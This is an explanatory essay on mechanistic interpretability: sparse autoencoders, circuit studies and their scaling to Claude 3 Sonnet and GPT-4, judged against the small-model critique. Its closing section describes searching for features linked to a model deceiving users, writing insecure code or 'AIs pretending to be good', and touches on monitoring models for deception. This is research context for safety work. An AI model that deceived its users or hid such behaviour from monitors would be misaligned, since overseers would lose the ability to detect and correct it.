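# Interpretability at frontier scale: what the AI labs' large-model projects show about the small-model critique

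## The small-model critique and what would answer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but its developers usually do not know what procedure those numbers carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that procedure to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers hope that understanding the procedure will help them catch faults that ordinary testing misses.

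For years, most interpretability research studied small networks. The small-model critique is that results from small models, toy tasks and chosen examples may not carry over to the systems that matter. From 2024 on, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the field's methods to much larger models, including some production models, which companies serve to their users. Whether those projects answer the critique depends on the specific objection, since critics also questioned the tasks and the choice of examples.

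### Layers, features and circuits

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part contains several "heads" that work in parallel, each copying information from one token's position to another's. The MLP is made up of neurons and processes each position separately.

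Each part reads the list of numbers, computes something and adds its result to the list without overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions (numbers per token) in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The channel is crowded because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

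Reading a language model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team, then at OpenAI, found no subtle property that the three share. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can interpret it directly. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers its parts output on a given input) that researchers take to stand for one concept. The direction may run along a single neuron, but it usually combines many.

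The leading explanation for why a network mixes its concepts this way is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is manageable as long as few features are active at once.

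In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks with artificial data. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon. This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

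A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together do an identifiable job. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector uses features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Later researchers often use the word more loosely, for a group of attention heads or other components.

The sparse autoencoder is the field's main tool for separating superposed features. Older statistical methods cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so they are no use if the superposition hypothesis is right. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large set, called its dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023)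 applied the method to a one-layer transformer. The layer had 512 neurons, and Anthropic's summary of the paper reports more than 4,000 features from it. The method did not require a list of concepts beforehand, which bears on the critique because much of the earlier work began from a guess about what to look for.

### The work that drew the criticism

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is a long article about a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves, and much of it covers a single neuron. The team explained that they chose these neurons because curves are a modest step up from the simple edges that everyone agrees such networks detect, artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to it. They gathered thorough evidence by generating the images that activate the neuron most,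 rotating natural images to watch its response fade while a neighbouring neuron's rose, and rendering synthetic curves across a range of orientations and curvatures.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. After hundreds of curves, afterimages made it hard to tell faint curves from illusions. The labels matched the neuron's strong responses well, but strong responses are rare. When the team estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55 percent. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They may well be right, but the analysis took a great deal of work for one neuron in a network with thousands.

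Interpretability work on language models started with even smaller models. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, had 96 layers with both attention and MLPs. The researchers had made much less progress on understanding MLPs and called leaving them out a major weakness.

The best-known study of a model trained on ordinary text came a year later. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. The team worked backwards from the output to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's signal with its signal on a similar sentence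 with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell.

The search found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads mark the name that occurs twice. Others steer the final group of heads away from that name, and the final group copies the remaining name to the output. To test this circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit's positions with average values. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

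The circuit did less well on a harder test. If it is a complete account, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do equal damage to both. This was roughly true for random selections of heads, but a search for the worst selections found gaps as large as 87 percent of the original preference. The team had already found that disabling the main name-copying heads reduced performance by only 5 percent, because other heads began to do the same job. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit reproduced the behaviour but was demonstrably incomplete. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where a few heads again drove the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

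Researchers still study GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, published in May 2026, uses the same model and the same task, and gives sensible reasons for doing so: the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is a single token, and there is a literature to compare with. But these same reasons also lead a field to spend years on one task.

### What the critics said

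In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and judged the state of the field "largely unproductive". They found that many of the successes of circuit analysis involved toy models and took intensive effort from experts. They called cherry-picking harmful and pervasive, because so many papers showcase individual successes without showing how often the method fails. They recommended that teams explaining circuits also test their methods on neurons or subtasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and report the failures.

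Räuker and colleagues also warned that success at small scale can mislead. Researchers often try out methods on small networks that do simple jobs, such as recognising handwritten digits. Capsule networks, a design with some built-in interpretability, did impressively on that task but had not become competitive on larger image datasets. Räuker and colleagues also regard an explanation of a neuron as a hypothesis until someone has derived predictions from it and checked them, a step they thought the literature too often skipped.

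In 2023, Stephen Casper, one of the survey's lead authors and then a doctoral student at MIT, criticized the part of the field that works on AI safety for cherry-picking results, relying on toy models and tasks, lacking scalability, and failing to do useful things. His criticisms overlap with the survey's, as one would expect from a shared author, so the two should not count as independent verdicts.

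Casper's most distinctive argument is about the labour of coming up with hypotheses. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper said that mechanistic interpretability has two steps: coming up with a hypothesis about the procedure a network follows, and testing whether the network follows it. Casper thought the testing was tractable, but coming up with the hypothesis seemed about as hard as getting a computer to write a program from a description, a problem that has resisted a general solution for decades. Casper said the field had got around this by choosing problems where the hypothesis is easy to come up with.

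Indirect object identification fits that description. Wang and colleagues picked the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which is to output whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Anybody can write that rule down before examining the model. Explaining a behaviour is much harder when no one has a rule in mind, and those are the behaviours people use neural networks for.

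Filan objected that the comparison with program-writing was too pessimistic, since a researcher has the network's complete weights to work from. Casper agreed that this makes the problem more like translating from one programming language to another. He thought the extra information would help in practice, but knew of no proof that it removes the difficulty. Filan also suggested aiming for something more modest, like the type checkers that let programmers catch certain errors without understanding a whole program. Casper liked the idea but could think of few examples of it. I don't think either side won the exchange, but it does show that the labour problem depends on how complete an explanation one demands.

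The remaining complaint was that interpretability had yielded few tools that an engineer would choose over the alternatives. In the name-completion study, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict which sentences would make GPT-2 small fail. The circuit detects the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. As predicted, the model then preferred the wrong name more often, 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. But the team conceded that someone could have found such sentences, with enough effort, without knowing about the circuit. Räuker and colleagues favoured a harder test, in which one party plants a flaw in a model and others see whether an interpretability tool helps a person find it.

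### The case for small models

Researchers chose small models deliberately. Elhage and colleagues found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible transformers and work up, hoping to find patterns that recur in larger ones. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to biology's model organisms, such as the flies and mice from which biologists have learned about many other species. Olah and colleagues defended a narrow focus as necessary for rigour. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely, but someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, which makes claims about the circuit falsifiable.

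All of this depends on what Olah and colleagues call universality, the conjecture that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Similarly, biologists could learn little about other animals from flies if they had no biology in common. The evidence for universality in 2020 was thin. Curve detectors had been found in four image classifiers of different designs, and the team described its evidence as anecdotal. If universality proved mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

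In the interview with Filan, Casper said that engineers constantly benefit from theoretical and exploratory research, if indirectly, but objected to it taking up most of the effort in AI safety. The survey also supports continuing exploratory work. Filan added that researchers may learn from toy problems what kinds of structure make a network explicable at all. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the effort should go to exploratory work, and how much researchers can infer about a large model from a result on a small one.

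*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of whether circuit analysis works on large models. It studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers examined how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. The standard techniques carried over without much trouble and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that drive the output. Some of the heads appeared to track an answer's place in the list, as "the Nth item". But when the researchers made a modest change to the task, replacing the usual A, B, C and D with random labels, that account explained only part of what the heads did.

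### Five charges and their tests

The Chinchilla result is hard to judge as an answer to the small-model critique because the critique combines five complaints, and each requires different evidence.

| Charge | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The models are small | The same methods give explanations that pass causal tests in production models or others of similar size |
| The examples are chosen | Success rates on features, prompts or tasks that researchers draw at random, with the failures counted |
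| The tasks are toy | Correct explanations of behaviour for which nobody could have written down the rule in advance |
| The labour does not scale | Software that proposes and tests explanations, so that expert hours grow far more slowly than the model |
| The results are not useful against simpler methods | Wins over cheaper techniques, under equal conditions, on a job that somebody needs done |

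Studying a larger model answers only the criticism that the models are too small. A team can still pick its ten best examples, and a larger model offers more to pick from. The task can also still be simple. Chinchilla was large, but matching the text of a multiple-choice answer to its letter is about as simple a task as one could give it. A study of GPT-2 small that sampled its cases at random would do more to answer the charge of cherry-picking than a selection of striking features from a frontier model.

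Even the objection about size needs answering again from time to time, because newer systems have superseded Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models on which Anthropic and OpenAI first tried these methods at scale. As of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A result on Claude 3 Sonnet can show that the methods do not break down at the size of a 2024 production model, but extending it to newer models requires either assuming universality again or doing a new study.

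Sparse autoencoders take over part of the work that Cammarata did by eye, since training finds candidate features without an expert's guess. But the computation required grows with the model. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer they want to study, and that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. A person or another model must then work out what each feature means and check the answer.

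Studying larger models does the least to answer the charge that interpretability isn't useful, because usefulness depends on how a method compares with the alternatives. A company that wants to know whether its model is about to give dangerous advice can read the model's output, ask another model to read it, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one labelled property in the activations. An account of the model's features could be entirely correct and still be worse than the probe at detecting dangerous advice.

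## Training dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer transformer, which left open whether the method would work on a model that people actually use. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

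Both teams successfully trained dictionaries on models this large and found features that people could recognise. They also measured what the dictionaries left out, and those measurements are more informative about the small-model critique than the features are.

### How the autoencoders work

At each token, the residual stream at a given layer is a vector, which we can call $x$. The autoencoder converts $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. The half that produces the list is the encoder. In Anthropic's version, the strength of feature $i$ is

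$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how far the activations point along a learned direction $w_i$. The number $b_i$ shifts the result up or down, and the ReLU function replaces anything negative with zero, which switches the feature off. The decoder then adds up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

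$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ huge, which would avoid the penalty without making the features' activity any sparser.

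Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. A side effect is shrinkage, in which features are measured as weaker than they are. Suppose that a single feature of unit length is present with a true strength of 10, and that $\lambda$ is 5, the value Anthropic used. If the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of $a$, the loss is $(10 - a)^2 + 5a$, which is smallest when $a$ is 7.5. Raising $a$ to 10 would remove the remaining reconstruction error of 6.25 but add 12.5 to the penalty. A feature with a true strength of 2 would disappear. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders, however many features they trained.

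OpenAI's team avoided the penalty. Their encoder computes a strength for every feature (they call features "latents"), keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

The decoder is the same as before, apart from notation, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Since $k$ fixes the number of active latents directly, nothing pushes their strengths towards zero. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the choice of active latents and then searching for the strengths that would rebuild $x$ best. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths in the ReLU autoencoders, as one would expect from shrinkage, but not in the TopK autoencoders. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two designs, so the ReLU version must also have been choosing worse features or learning worse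 directions for them. TopK also has a drawback: it gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

### The two training runs

| | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Place in the model | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
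| Features | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | 16 million in the largest |
| Control on sparsity | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Dead features | About 2, 35 and 65 percent | 7 percent |

The Anthropic team chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because it might reduce the problem of features spread across several layers. They expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. OpenAI's team chose a layer closer to the output because it wanted one that was rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. It trained its dictionary on 40 billion tokens.

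All three Sonnet dictionaries had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent as reconstruction error. The same method had done better on a small model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from that April, includes results for the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, where the same $\lambda$ of 5 gave about 33 active features per token and an error of 16 percent. The dictionary sizes and layers differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a large model's activations are harder to describe in a few features.

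The limit of 300 also surprised some readers. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) recalled an earlier rule of thumb that most models have 20 to 100 active features. Joseph Bloom, another researcher, replied that the true number might be very high. Neither figure can be checked, because nobody knows how many concepts a model uses at one token.

Both teams also trained their autoencoders on inputs that differ from what users send. Anthropic had fine-tuned Sonnet for conversation, but Templeton and colleagues used text that resembled its pretraining data and contained no conversations between a person and an assistant. Gao and colleagues cut their text into stretches of 64 tokens, which they said might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are active there,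 so short stretches may make the reconstruction look better than it would be on a long document.

### Dead features

A dead feature is one that never activates over a long sample of text, which both teams set at 10 million tokens. It uses memory and computation but describes nothing. In the April notes, Anthropic had reported that less than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training, few enough that the team had stopped using special measures against them. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, 65 percent were dead, leaving about 12 million live features out of 34 million. A procedure that had seemed settled on smaller runs failed on the largest one, which is the kind of surprise that critics of small-model research warn about.

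Dead latents turned out to be largely an engineering problem. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90 percent of the latents died, even in a dictionary of 2 million trained on GPT-2 small. They found two remedies. The first was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially detects the same pattern it writes. The second was to add a loss term that trains the dead latents closest to activating, typically 512 of them, to rebuild the part of $x$ that the live latents left unreconstructed. This gives dead latents a training signal they would otherwise lack, and adds only about 10 percent to the computation.

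Anthropic's April procedure already included the matching starting directions, so these can't have been enough on their own to prevent dead features at the size of the Sonnet runs. The extra loss term more likely explains why only 7 percent of OpenAI's features were dead. That left GPT-4's dictionary with about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as large.

### Scaling laws for dictionaries

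Large autoencoders are too expensive to tune by trial and error. Both teams therefore trained many smaller ones and looked for scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how the loss falls as computation or dictionary size grows. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the computation by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found that, with the best split between the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law as compute increased. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the 34-million-feature autoencoder, and extrapolated a similar trend to choose learning rates. Anthropic keeps Sonnet's size secret and left the units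 off some of the plots, so outsiders can see the shape of these laws but not all the numbers.

OpenAI's team printed its formulas. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give the best error for a fixed amount of computation on GPT-4 as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of that used to pretrain GPT-4. $L$ is the share of the variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the exponent is small, halving the reducible part of the error takes nearly 4,000 times as much computation. If the curve held far beyond the runs it was fitted to, an autoencoder trained with as much computation as GPT-4's pretraining would still fail to reconstruct about 15 percent of the variance.

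The constant 0.09 is an error that no amount of computation would remove. The team had not expected one, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle rebuild anything, but the formula fitted much better with it. They guess that part of the activations is either unstructured noise or has structure that a list of sparse features doesn't capture. The second possibility would be a problem for the whole approach, and a scaling law doesn't show which explanation is right.

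A separate formula covers GPT-4 autoencoders trained until they stop improving, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term is a floor that a larger dictionary cannot lower. With $k = 32$ active latents, halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many latents. With $k = 128$, it takes about 23 times as many, so enlarging the dictionary helps more when $k$ is larger. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 also lowers the floor from about 20 percent of the variance to about 18 percent. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the residual stream. The series excludes the 16-million-latent autoencoder because the team ran out of computation before it converged.

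In the experiment most relevant to the small-model critique, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself, with $k$ fixed at 32. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A scaling law from a small model would therefore have been too optimistic about GPT-4, and GPT-4's law may likewise be too optimistic about a larger successor.

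The loss may also be the wrong thing to predict. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect stand-in. Gao and colleagues point out that a wide dictionary can reach low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from. An infinitely wide autoencoder could have one latent for every possible vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but it would be useless as an explanation.

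### OpenAI's four measures of quality

Because of this, Gao and colleagues judged their autoencoders in four other ways, but they did not run every test on GPT-4.

| Measure | Procedure | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 |
| Probe loss | For each of 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, find the single latent that best predicts the label | GPT-2 small and several GPT-4 autoencoders |
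| Explainability | Write simple text patterns that predict when a latent activates, and check them | GPT-2 small |
| Ablation sparsity | Set one latent to zero and measure how widely the model's output changes | GPT-2 small |

The probe tasks include the sentiment of a review, the language of a text and whether the person described is alive. On GPT-4, the scores improved as training went on, although the autoencoder never saw the labels. In the 16-million-latent run, the relevant latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. The best latents also did better than individual dimensions of the residual stream. The test's weakness is that it only covers features that somebody thought of in advance.

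For explainability, the team wanted to catch descriptions that are too broad. An earlier automated method had given a high score to the description "stop" for a neuron that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". That description has good recall, since it covers every case where the neuron activates, but poor precision, since it also covers many where it doesn't. Using GPT-4 to check precision was too expensive, so the team used a cheaper program that takes a passage where the latent activates, trims it to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by wildcards. The quality of the resulting patterns varied widely, from 97 percent precision and 56 percent recall for one latent to about 5 percent on both measures for another.

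The team then replaced the real latents with these patterns' predictions and ran GPT-2 small. In the best case, the model did better than a table that predicts each token from the one before it, but most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed remained unexplained. The patterns can capture only very simple regularities, so a better method of explanation might have recovered more.

The ablation results were more encouraging. If a latent is a natural unit of the model's computation, removing it should affect only a few possible next tokens. Zeroing a latent in GPT-2 small had an effect equivalent to changing 10 to 14 percent of the possible outputs, compared with 60 percent for zeroing one dimension of the residual stream.

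Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Raising the number of active latents improved the probe and ablation scores but made latents harder to explain, so there is no single best setting. But the two measures closest to the purpose of interpretability, whether a person can explain a latent and whether it has a focused effect, come from a 12-layer model. Gao and colleagues note that the results were similar in quality where they tested both small and large models. Their own impressions differed, however: most latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, but they had not yet found a single clear meaning for a large fraction of GPT-4's.

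### Why one autoencoder scored both 98.2 percent and 10 percent

The downstream loss of the GPT-4 autoencoder gives two very different pictures depending on the baseline. The older way to report it is as the share of the loss "recovered". Researchers record how well the model predicts text normally, how well it does with the rebuilt activations, and how well it does with the activations set to zero. The score is

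$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{rebuilt}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{normal}}}$$

By this measure, OpenAI's autoencoder scores 98.2 percent. But setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed and makes the model's predictions terrible, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and the loss with a zeroed stream were 12, an autoencoder that raised the loss to 2.18 would recover 98.2 percent.

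An increase of 0.18 matters for a strong language model because improving such a model by that much is very hard. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much pretraining computation a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with rebuilt activations. They found that it would need 10 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. OpenAI's public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), makes the same comparison.

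Both numbers are correct, but the 10 percent is more informative to anyone who wants to explain a frontier model. The autoencoder loses the kind of improvement that a company pays for when it multiplies its training computation by ten. The comparison measures only average loss, so it doesn't show which abilities suffer most, or that GPT-4 behaves like a particular smaller model when the autoencoder is in place. The autoencoder also hadn't fully converged, so training the same dictionary for longer would presumably have improved its score.

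### Features across languages and images

Some of the dictionaries' features were much more abstract than those from small models. In the one-layer transformer, a typical feature predicted common nouns in a general context, such as biological terms after "the" in a text about biology. Sonnet's features often respond to an idea in whatever form it appears.

The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, even though the team trained the autoencoder only on text. This is good evidence that the autoencoder found a direction Sonnet itself uses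 to represent the bridge, rather than a pattern in the wording.

Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. Some features respond to both discussions and instances of a concept, such as security flaws. Gao and colleagues likewise found GPT-4 latents that respond to one concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

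These examples show something that a one-layer model could not have shown, but they don't establish how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues found that features for the basic elements of Python code carried over to similar languages such as Java but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was their only concrete example of one that spanned very different programming languages. They also had trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, and the Wikipedia test was a basic check on one feature.

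### The concepts that got no feature

To find out what was missing, Templeton and colleagues took families of related concepts and looked for a feature for each concept. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept and recorded the five features that activated most strongly on its final token. Sonnet then described each feature based on the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. The standard was fairly strict, so a feature for "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a feature for Feynman.

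Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them. But even the dictionary of 34 million features had a feature for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The model evidently had knowledge that the dictionary did not represent as separate features.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends mostly on how often it occurs. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common elements nearly always had a feature and rare ones did not. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When the team rescaled the results by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

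The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is some 80 times rarer and would almost certainly not have one. Finding it would take a dictionary with about a billion live features.

Larger dictionaries add features for new concepts, but they also split existing concepts into more specific features, so the number of concepts does not grow in step with the number of features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two more specific features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of features about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

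The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would find no single feature for it, and would have to know which combination to look for. This weakens one of the method's main attractions, that it needs no list of concepts beforehand.

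It's also unclear why the rule holds. The autoencoder's training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet may represent rare concepts poorly, or it may represent them well and the autoencoder had too few examples to learn them. The London boroughs example suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the gaps.

### What a complete dictionary would cost

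Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They thought that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet had, which they called untenable. These were judgements rather than calculations, since they had no estimate of how many features there are and no way to know whether they had found them all. OpenAI similarly guessed that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

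If the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, then going from 12 million live features to a billion requires about 80 times as many features and 80 times as much text. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of almost 7,000 for one layer. By OpenAI's measurements, the factor would be about 1,500, because the text that its GPT-4 autoencoders needed before they stopped improving grew only as the number of latents to the power 0.65. But Gao and colleagues say that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would be learning from fewer and fewer tokens.

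Dictionary training has since become more efficient in some ways. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a new procedure that replaces the ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its strength is below a learned threshold and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token, which TopK doesn't allow. A new sparsity penalty levels off for strong activations, so it does not keep pushing them down. Templeton and colleagues had tried a penalty of this type in 2024 and found that it made features less interpretable, for reasons they did not understand. The new procedure also applies a small penalty to features that fail to activate, which the team found extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead features. This avoids a good deal of wasted compute, but even if every feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary had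 been alive, the compute per live feature would have fallen by a factor of less than three.

Both teams saw more promise in a mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them on each input. An autoencoder built this way would not have to compute the strength of every feature at every token. Researchers have since built such autoencoders, including the multi-expert design in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025).

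Reducing the computation needed would not solve the shortage of data on rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train its GPT-4 dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic proposed learning rare features from less text by also using information about how each activation affects the model's output. The team tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer, and the features seemed about as good as those learned the ordinary way.

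## Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues' dictionary, though incomplete, contained far more features than anyone could read through, so they searched it for features connected with ways a language model might do harm, such as deceiving its users or writing insecure code. They then adjusted the strength of some of these features while Sonnet was running and looked at how its output changed.

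These experiments matter to the small-model critique because they are causal tests on a production model. They test whether a feature can push the model's behaviour in the direction its description suggests, but not whether the feature becomes active when the model behaves that way on its own. Anyone monitoring a model for deception would need to know the latter.

### Searching millions of features

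The team usually began by giving Sonnet a short prompt about a concept and looking at which features activated most strongly on one of the prompt's tokens. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The researchers could quickly scan labels produced by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it.

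A single prompt often activates features for punctuation or grammar that are unrelated to the concept being studied. The team therefore used sets of prompts, kept only the features active on all of them, and often excluded features that were also active on "negative" prompts. Claude models wrote some of the sets, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. Negative examples were especially important for images, because some features activate on almost any picture. A photograph of Taylor Swift served as a negative example in the search for features specific to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. To find a feature for unsafe code, the researchers trained a linear classifier on feature activity over a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs.

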